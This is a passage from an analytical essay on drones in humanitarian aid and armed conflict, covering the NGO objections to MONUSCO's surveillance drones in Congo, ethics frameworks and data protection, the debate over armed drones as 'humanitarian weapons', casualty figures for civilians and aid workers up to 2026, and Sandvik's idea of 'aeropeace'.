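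A further objection was that the mission had not explained the drones to local people, and neither residents nor armed groups could tell a relief flight from a military one. The NGOs feared losing acceptance, and with it the ability to reach people at all. Frances Charles of World Vision said in World Vision's *UN drones making aid work in DRC harder, say aid agencies* (2014) that when the lines blur, "ultimately people suffer". This is an appeal to humanity, the remaining principle and the one that could also count against the refusal. If an image would have shown displaced families whom nobody knew about, turning it down could have left them without help.

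The NGOs classed the drones as a military asset, which aid agencies could still use as a last resort in exceptional circumstances. They seem to have done so by applying a test from OCHA. Gilman had suggested that agencies judge whether a mission's drones were civilian or military by transparency, acceptance and community engagement, and the North Kivu Chef de Mission forum used nearly the same words when it found all three questionable.

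The evidence about local opinion was thin. The NGOs called it anecdotal, and they had an interest in keeping their distance from an unpopular mission. The point about scheduling is stronger because it does not depend on what anyone believed. It is also the clearest case of targeting logic reaching aid work, since military decisions about where to look would have influenced where aid went. The cause was mostly institutional, though, and photographs from a UN helicopter on the same schedule would have raised the same objection. The drone's selling point, that a single 12-hour flight could serve soldiers and aid workers at once, made the problem worse.

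MONUSCO was not persuaded, and in the drones' third year it wrote that their contribution to the mission's success was "in no doubt". It still listed protecting civilians and monitoring armed groups together among the drones' routine tasks. Other critics doubted that MONUSCO could analyse or act on what the drones recorded.

### Keeping drones out of wars

Gilman had recommended in June 2014 that aid agencies use drones in natural disasters and avoid them in conflicts, where they were "still too complex and hard to separate from military uses". His paper did not necessarily represent OCHA's official view, but both Sandvik and Meier had advised on it, so it was about the closest thing to a shared position on the subject. His reasons were mostly practical. Soldiers do not like being filmed from above and may shoot the drones down. Civilians may mistake a relief drone for one sent to spy or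 attack, and even a one-kilogram drone can carry explosives.

One suggestion was bright paint, perhaps for a low-flying drone carrying medicine across a front line with the consent of both sides, but he doubted that it would work. One model that flew over Tacloban after Haiyan was effectively invisible above 150 metres, whatever its colour.

Alyoscia D'Onofrio of the International Rescue Committee thought the advice was backwards. He argued that drones would be most useful in fragile places, because a strong state could respond to a disaster without foreign agencies and their aircraft. He also thought that painting drones "bordered on the silly", since people in war zones already struggle to tell aid workers from UN soldiers, despite their logos and flags.

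Meier defended OCHA in iRevolutions' *Reflections on the Use of UAVs in Humanitarian Interventions*. He agreed about the danger of misunderstanding and said this was why OCHA had advised against flights in conflicts. Drones had already proved useful in natural disasters, in strong states as well as weak ones. He also expected attitudes to change, as they had with satellites, which people once associated with Sputnik and nuclear war but now associated with Google Maps. He thought the risk of misunderstanding might almost disappear if communities flew the drones and analysed the pictures themselves, which was the aim of a project in Port-au-Prince.

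Meier made the stronger argument about natural disasters. D'Onofrio's worry is harder to dismiss, because earthquakes and floods also strike countries at war, and OCHA's distinction gives aid coordinators little guidance in those cases. The comparison between drones and satellites is also weak, because villagers don't hear satellites overhead and no satellite has fired a missile at a neighbour's house.

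### Legal flights and accepted ones

Even relief flights far from any war need permission, and in 2014 it was often unclear who could give it. Gilman called law and regulation the biggest obstacles to wider use of drones. Many countries where aid agencies work had few or no rules for civilian drones, so operators had to negotiate case by case. In Tacloban, the mayor cleared one team's flights by special agreement. Existing rules could also hinder relief flights, because many countries forbade flying within 5 kilometres of a commercial airport, and relief operations tend to gather around airports.

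Drones also crash. In 2006 a European force supporting the UN in Congo lost two drones. One was shot down, and the other crashed in Kinshasa, killing one person and injuring others. The Tacloban team had insurance against damage and injury from a malfunction, but a British industry group complained that many operators flew without third-party cover. Sandvik and colleagues cite a September 2015 report that MONUSCO had failed for eight months to collect the debris of a crashed drone, and had long delayed compensation for the farmers whose fields the crash destroyed.

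Data protection is a different problem because the harm can come long after the aircraft has landed. A mapping flight may record an unlicensed business, an illegally built house or the route a displaced family took. Few African countries had comprehensive privacy laws, as Sandvik warned in 2013, so Gilman wanted agencies to set their own policies on what data they would share, how long they would keep it and how they would secure it. Security was a real concern because insurgents had intercepted video from American Predator drones for years.

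The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Brussels Privacy Hub later published a handbook with five basic principles, which Wang and colleagues summarise. An agency should process personal data fairly and lawfully, for a specified purpose, in proportion to that purpose, in the smallest amount needed, and accurately. The limit on purpose is relevant to Congo, where the NGOs feared that images collected for relief would be used to guide an attack. Consent is harder to obtain because an agency cannot ask everyone who lives beneath a long flight. The handbook therefore offers other legal grounds, such as a person's vital interests or an organisation's public mandate.

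A drone operator can follow all these rules and people may still reject the drone. Sandvik and colleagues distinguish legality from legitimacy with two examples: governments claim that targeted killing is legal, though much of the public thinks it illegitimate, and a journalist's drone that films police beating peaceful protesters may be illegal but widely approved. MONUSCO's drones had a fairly strong legal position because the Security Council and the Congolese government had approved them, but thirteen NGOs still wanted no involvement with them. In the typhoon exercise, officials might authorise the flight to the damaged hospital only after workers had cleared the roads. A team that flew without waiting would break the law, but many people would probably forgive it.

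### Rules for good use

Some researchers accept most of these worries and propose better procedures in response. Wang and colleagues built an ethics framework from a literature review, consultations with experts and fieldwork in Nepal and Malawi. Aid organisations using it are meant to keep five values in mind: bringing the most benefit with the least harm, justice, respect for autonomy, good governance and the humanitarian principles. They then work through five questions: what a drone would contribute to solving the problem, whether the ethical conditions for using one exist, whether there are regulatory concerns, whether the use fits humanitarian principles, and how to carry it out responsibly.

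The first question may be the most useful, because it gives an agency a chance to decide it does not need a drone. In Malawi, where drones carried medical supplies to two islands, Wang and colleagues heard the concern that the money and effort could have gone into laboratory equipment or more health workers. The fourth question would have led an NGO in Goma to much the same answer as the refusal of 2014. But the framework has no rule for ranking values that conflict, as they did in Goma, where the pictures might have helped people but the association might have harmed them. Its makers intended it to support discussion and acknowledge that they consulted mainly aid practitioners and academics.

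They also compared six existing guides with 27 ethical concerns from the literature. No guide covered more than 20, and none dealt with the balance of power between aid organisations and the drone industry, which was Sandvik and Lohne's starting point. One of the six came from Meier's Humanitarian UAV Network and the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative. In 2014 the network promoted using drones outside conflicts, but by 2021 its guidelines included an obligation to engage responsibly in places affected by conflict.

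Aimee van Wynsberghe and Tina Comes argue that aid work needs robot ethics, the study of how machines affect the people who deal with them, as well as humanitarian principles. They warn that aid workers who assess a crisis through images may lose their understanding of the local context and, over time, their skills. In their view, people in the crisis may also lose dignity, because nobody tells them what the drone is recording and because its presence affects their bodies and behaviour in ways its operators ignore. They add that less face-to-face contact threatens the principle of humanity.

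This is the most developed account of how distance might harm aid work. It remains a prediction about the effects of drones, and the loss of skill in particular would be difficult to measure. It also applies to some uses of drones more than others. A team that walks into a settlement, explains its small drone and leaves a map behind may learn more about the place than it would have without the drone.

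### Drones over war zones in 2026

People living under drones already feared them by 2012, when research from Pakistan described families keeping children home from school because of the aircraft overhead. Gilman cited this research and warned that an extra drone there might do more harm than good, even if it was sent to help. The number of places where this applies has since grown. GISF's *How drones are reshaping humanitarian space*, a 2026 paper from a network of NGO security staff, cites a count by the monitoring group Insecurity Insight of at least 426 incidents from 2016 to 2024 in which drones carrying explosives disrupted aid work or medical care. Such incidents occurred in five countries in 2022 and in twelve in 2024.

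The kind of drone has changed as well. Between about 2014 and 2017, Islamic State fighters fitted shop-bought quadcopters with grenades, and other armed groups copied them. In many wars, the drones people now have most reason to fear are small civilian ones, which were supposed to be free of the Global Hawk's military past. This technology moved from civilian to military use, the opposite of the direction that Sandvik and Lohne studied. Meier was right that familiarity would change what people thought of drones, but people in these places became familiar with them through attacks.

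GISF describes the result as a "suspicion feedback loop". When a drone appears, people on the ground interpret it through their existing fears, whoever sent it, and trust nearby agencies a little less. Governments tighten their rules, armed groups watch more closely and NGOs share less about their movements, all of which looks suspicious to everyone else. An NGO can look like a spy if it uses a drone to assess needs, or like a collaborator or a target if it is seen beneath someone else's.

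GISF drew on published research and anonymised reports from its member NGOs but did not survey residents, so its findings are better evidence of what aid agencies are experiencing than of what villagers think. Agencies used to protect themselves by being conspicuous, with marked vehicles and known faces. A drone operator can now easily read the logo on the roof of a car, but may not respect it. In Insecurity Insight's data, being identifiable as an NGO has not reliably made attacks more or less likely.

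A security manager may have to mark a vehicle to get permission to travel, while knowing that drones have hit similar vehicles elsewhere. Some NGOs have responded by removing their markings, varying their routes and saying less about where they are going. That may keep their staff alive, but it makes them look more secretive to the people whose trust they need.

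## Whether an armed drone can be humanitarian

In *Drones for Good*, Sandvik and colleagues set out the case for the "humanitarian weapon", the part of the subject that Sandvik and Lohne had found hardest, mainly to criticise it. The case runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments will use military force anyway.
2. Drone crews can tell civilians from fighters more reliably than people using other weapons, so they kill fewer bystanders.
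3. Drones keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, achieve military goals sooner and stop small conflicts from growing into full-scale wars.
4. Drones are therefore the most humanitarian way to use force.

Even if all the premises are true, they support only a comparison between weapons. If one weapon would kill five bystanders and another would kill twenty, the first is better, and a commander who has both probably ought to choose it. But a drone strike is not relief, and the comparison is just as sound without the word "humanitarian".

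### Drones and the decision to use force

A drone strike may well save lives if it replaces a bombing raid, but even a careful strike adds to the dead if there would otherwise have been no attack. Mégret (2013), in *The Humanitarian Problem with Drones*, notes that drones arguably allow a limited, clandestine kind of warfare that ordinary troops could not wage. The American strikes in Pakistan are the obvious example, since a ground campaign there was never likely. Sandvik and colleagues add that describing military operations as humanitarian may make the use of force in general seem more legitimate.

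The claim that force would be used even without drones is more plausible in civil wars. *Death on Delivery* (2025), a report by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns for controls on armed drones, examined strikes by six African states, most of which were already fighting insurgents at home. Without drones, they would probably have used artillery, helicopters or ground troops. In these wars, the argument that armed drones can be humanitarian therefore depends on whether drones spare civilians.

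### Distinction, proportionality and the civilian dead

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, has two main tests for an attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. A related duty of precaution requires attackers to check their targets and take feasible steps to reduce harm. These rules can therefore permit a strike that kills civilians and prohibit one aimed at a market even if it kills nobody. Separate rules determine whether a state may go to war, so an army could pass both tests throughout an illegal war.

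In theory, drones are well suited to these tests. They can hover above a target, get close to it and strike precisely, and Mégret finds nothing inherently indiscriminate in the technology. The crew may sit thousands of miles from danger in a room with officers and lawyers, and investigators can check the recording. Some critics fear that distance makes crews callous. Mégret thinks distance probably affects a government's willingness to use force more than the care crews take in using it, and he cites anecdotal evidence that some drone pilots suffer from post-traumatic stress.

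He also argues that the operator's safety should change how much civilian harm the law allows. In his view, the law allowed some civilian deaths on the assumption that attackers had to trade their own safety against that of civilians. A pilot who flies low for a better look at a target, for example, risks his life. A drone crew on another continent doesn't face this trade-off, so it has less excuse for killing bystanders. The argument is weaker for a soldier flying a small drone from a trench, because he is in danger too.

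The record of armed drones is much worse than their technology would suggest. Drone Wars UK found that strikes by large imported drones, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, killed at least 943 civilians in at least 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024, or about 19 per incident. Ethiopian strikes killed 490 of them, according to Swissinfo's mid-2025 report *Warfare rewired*. In October 2022 a strike on the Ethiopian village of Ch'obi killed more than 85 civilians. In December 2023 two misdirected Nigerian strikes killed at least 85 people, and perhaps as many as 125, who were celebrating the Islamic festival of Mawlud. The Nigerian strikes were attributed to an "error" of military intelligence, which better cameras would not necessarily have prevented.

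These figures do not establish that drones are worse than other weapons. Drone Wars UK counted incidents in which civilians died, so its total does not show how many strikes killed only fighters, or what artillery would have done to the same villages. The total does undermine the claim that precision by itself protects civilians. Cora Morris, who co-wrote the report, told Swissinfo that there "appears to be a very broad definition of who qualifies as a target". If an air force treats a whole district as hostile, greater accuracy only makes it more certain to kill the people it targets.

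The Conflict Intelligence Team, which tracks civilian casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. It found that the spread of high-precision munitions had not reduced harm to civilians and in some cases coincided with higher casualties. It attributed the harm first to the choices of the people using the weapons and only second to the weapons' technical characteristics.

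The premises are hard to satisfy in the same case. African governments at war with insurgents would probably have used force even without drones, but their drones have killed many civilians. The American programme came closer to the picture of lawyers watching a screen, but the claim that force was inevitable is weakest there. Its effect on civilians is also uncertain, since Mégret reports estimates ranging from a few dozen deaths to thousands.

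### Soldiers, settlements and enforcement

Drones do spare soldiers when only one side has them, but the advantage largely disappears when both sides do. In an April policy brief, Goxho (2026) writes that drones now cause about three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties in Ukraine. Russian soldiers advance in pairs or threes to avoid being seen from above. Drones have also done little to keep the war small. Ukraine expects to produce seven million of them in 2026 and is itself hit by at least 100 drone strikes a day.

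Sandvik and colleagues worried in 2016 that drone strikes would increasingly become "substitutes for political settlements", since the United States had relaxed its export restrictions and China and Israel were selling more armed drones abroad. Africa Defense Forum's *African Militaries' Growing Drone Use Takes a Heavy Toll on Civilians* (2025) quotes a similar warning, that governments may become "less willing to come to the negotiating table" as they grow more confident of winning. This is difficult to prove, because nobody can observe the negotiations that might have happened without drones. But it follows from the advantage that the weapon's defenders emphasise, since a government that loses few soldiers in a war has less reason to end it.

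A common reply is that the law is adequate and governments fail to enforce it. Belkis Wille of Human Rights Watch told Swissinfo that drones are "just a delivery mechanism" and that "the issue is enforcement". She describes in her research how Russian operators in Kherson use shop-bought quadcopters to drop explosives on cyclists, pedestrians and bus passengers. Such attacks are already illegal, and it is hard to see what a new rule against them would add.

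Still, drones can make the existing rules harder to enforce. The Center for Civilians in Conflict gives the example of Somalia in *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (Just Security, 2025). Two decades ago, investigators could confidently trace a drone strike there to the United States. Now the Turkish, Emirati and Somali militaries fly drones there, as do al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State, so bereaved families may not know whom to accuse. Radio jamming also gives armies a reason to build drones that select targets without a link to an operator, which would remove the person who is supposed to apply the legal tests.

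The appeal to enforcement also gives little support to the idea of a humanitarian weapon. If the result depends on who flies the drone and under what orders, the crew and its commanders deserve the credit for a restrained strike.

### From witness to weapon

David Whetham proposed that the UN Security Council authorise unarmed drones to act as "flying cameras" over places where atrocities were likely. The International Criminal Court would receive the footage as grounds for prosecution. Whetham saw this as a middle course between doing nothing and sending an army. He cited MONUSCO's drones to show what the technology could do, and hoped that fear of being recorded might deter future perpetrators.

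An objection published in 2016 is that using drones to watch for atrocities creates pressure to arm them. After a drone has filmed several massacres, people will ask why it could not have stopped the last one, and arming it with missiles will seem humane. The United States first used drones for surveillance over the Balkans, and then over Afghanistan to track Osama bin Laden. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it armed them for targeted killing, including outside declared war zones.

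The American example shows how easily a camera drone can become an armed one, but it is weak evidence that drones become armed because their operators can no longer bear to watch atrocities. The United States armed its drones to kill its enemies. MONUSCO's Falco drone was unarmed, though the mission had a mandate to fight, and a Security Council resolution could authorise cameras and forbid weapons. The pressure to intervene would be real, but it would fall on governments that already have other weapons, and they often resist it.

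In a smaller experiment in Kenya, the Sentinel Project, a Canadian charity, flew quadcopters in the Tana Delta to check rumours of impending violence, since false rumours had caused much of the fighting there. Gilman's paper for OCHA listed the project among the problematic uses of drones in conflict, because people on the ground cannot tell an unarmed drone from an armed one. A drone sent to observe can therefore frighten the people it is supposed to protect, even if nobody ever arms it.

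Whetham's hope that cameras would deter atrocities also looks weaker now, because the small drones that attack civilians in Ukraine carry cameras themselves. According to ASIS International's *Short Range High Impact Drones* (2026), a UN commission concluded that Russian short-range drone attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. Better evidence has not stopped the attacks, though it may still lead to convictions.

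### Cheap drones, civilians and aid workers

The case for the humanitarian weapon assumed that governments would control a fairly small number of expensive aircraft. At the start of the century an American military drone cost around $7 million, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, whereas a commercial model that can carry explosives may now cost $2,000. The center used data from the monitoring group ACLED to estimate that drone attacks in conflicts rose from 4,525 in 2023 to 19,704 in 2024. These totals include attacks on soldiers, so they measure the weapon's spread rather than its misuse. In Colombia, drone attacks roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, but The Guardian (2026) reports that most were aimed at police, army patrols and rival armed groups.

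Civilian deaths have risen too. UN monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Some of the attacks hit clearly marked ambulances. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts say 2025 was deadliest year of war for both Ukrainian and Russian civilians* (2026) reports 1,376 civilian deaths from drones in 2025 alone. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the second also covers Russia and occupied territory and is not limited to short-range drones. But the Conflict Intelligence Team found that drone deaths had nearly tripled since 2024.

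Drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in the first four months of 2026, according to OCHA's *World Humanitarian Day 2026*. Pabst, in *Militaries are drone-happy but populations are living in terror*, puts the death toll at 880 or more. That is nearly as many as Drone Wars UK documented in six countries over three years, though the methods differ.

The threat to aid workers is also recent. Insecurity Insight recorded fewer than ten drone incidents affecting aid or health care each year until 2022, then 84 in 2023 and 308 in 2024. In their article *Hovering Threats*, Insecurity Insight researchers Wille and Callus (2025) count at least 21 aid workers and 73 health workers killed by drones since 2016, more than three-quarters of them in 2024. Over half of the aid workers died while travelling.

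The record number of aid workers killed, injured or kidnapped in 2025 can't be blamed on drones alone. The total rose to 907 from 833 the year before, and Farge (2026), reporting for Reuters, attributes the record partly to armed drones. But Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026) shows that kidnappings nearly doubled to 235, a rise larger than the total increase. Of the 350 aid workers killed, 186 died in Gaza, 68 percent of them from aerial bombardment, a category that can include bombs from crewed aircraft. Another 71 died in Sudan, mostly from small arms fire.

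The link to drones is clearer in the figures for 2026. INEW, a network that campaigns against explosive weapons in towns, cites Insecurity Insight data in *World Humanitarian Day* (2026) showing that armed drones were involved in 43 percent of incidents that killed or injured aid workers, up from 17 percent in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect fewer attacks with other weapons, since OCHA had counted 82 aid workers killed by mid-August, well below the previous year's pace. But four aid convoys were hit in Ukraine in one week in May. In March a drone struck a residential neighbourhood of Goma, where the UN had launched its first drone in 2013. M23 rebels occupied the city by then, and MONUSCO peacekeepers came to inspect the damage.

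Advance warning may help when an army is willing to use it. OCHA runs a system that tells both sides in Ukraine about planned aid missions. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Drone warfare is tragically transforming humanitarian aid* (2026), OCHA recorded 268 instances of violence against aid staff or equipment in 2024 and 2025 when the system was not in use, and only two since 2015 when it was. This comparison is not a fair test, because the system needs at least three days' notice and so excludes emergency evacuations, which are probably among the most dangerous missions. Some organisations also think it too risky to tell the Russian army where they will be.

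The best current argument for armed drones is that they help Ukraine resist an invasion by Russia, which has a much larger defence budget, and that a successful defence may protect many civilians. This is a strong reason to supply them, but it has little to do with sparing bystanders, and it would make artillery shells humanitarian too. An interceptor drone that destroys an attacking drone before it reaches a town comes closer to being humanitarian, since its target has nobody on board.

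### Sandvik on drone war and "Aeropeace"

Sandvik has also turned to these wars. Her events page at PRIO lists a roundtable on 3 December 2024 called "The Rise of Drone Wars Against Civilians". The title echoes that of the 2014 article, but it refers to drones used against civilians rather than drones meant to help them.

A year later, Sandvik (2025) made a broader argument in *Aeropeace in airspace*, which looks back on a five-year project about fitting drones into Norwegian and European airspace. When the project began in 2020, she and her colleagues expected to follow the slow growth of commercial drone traffic, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that. Sandvik now distinguishes "Dronewar 1.0", which the United States began around 2002 with Predators and Reapers, from "Dronewar 2.0", in which armies use small armed drones on an unprecedented scale. She says plainly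 that Russia is waging an illegal war and Ukraine is defending itself, but she still finds legal and ethical problems in how Ukraine develops drones and tests them in combat.

Sandvik uses "aeropeace" to mean a peaceful sky, which she thinks any peaceful society now needs. Negative aeropeace is the absence of armed attacks, illegal incursions and interference with air traffic. European governments are pursuing this with radar, interceptor drones and "drone walls", networks of sensors and weapons along a border. Sandvik accepts that such defences may reduce the danger, but warns that they turn the lower airspace into a theatre of war. Bans on civilian drones, like the one Denmark imposed for five days during a series of European meetings, do not stop hostile aircraft.

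Positive Aeropeace would treat the lower airspace as a public common that belongs to everyone, with its use decided through elections and other forms of participation. Governments could not make some communities safer at the expense of others. Commercial drones could still fly, but under rules with strong accountability. Sandvik offers the idea for discussion and does not say how a government would implement it. Positive Aeropeace is also easier to imagine in Norway than in Sudan, where the armed forces flying the drones do not answer to the people below, and where even negative Aeropeace would save hundreds of lives.
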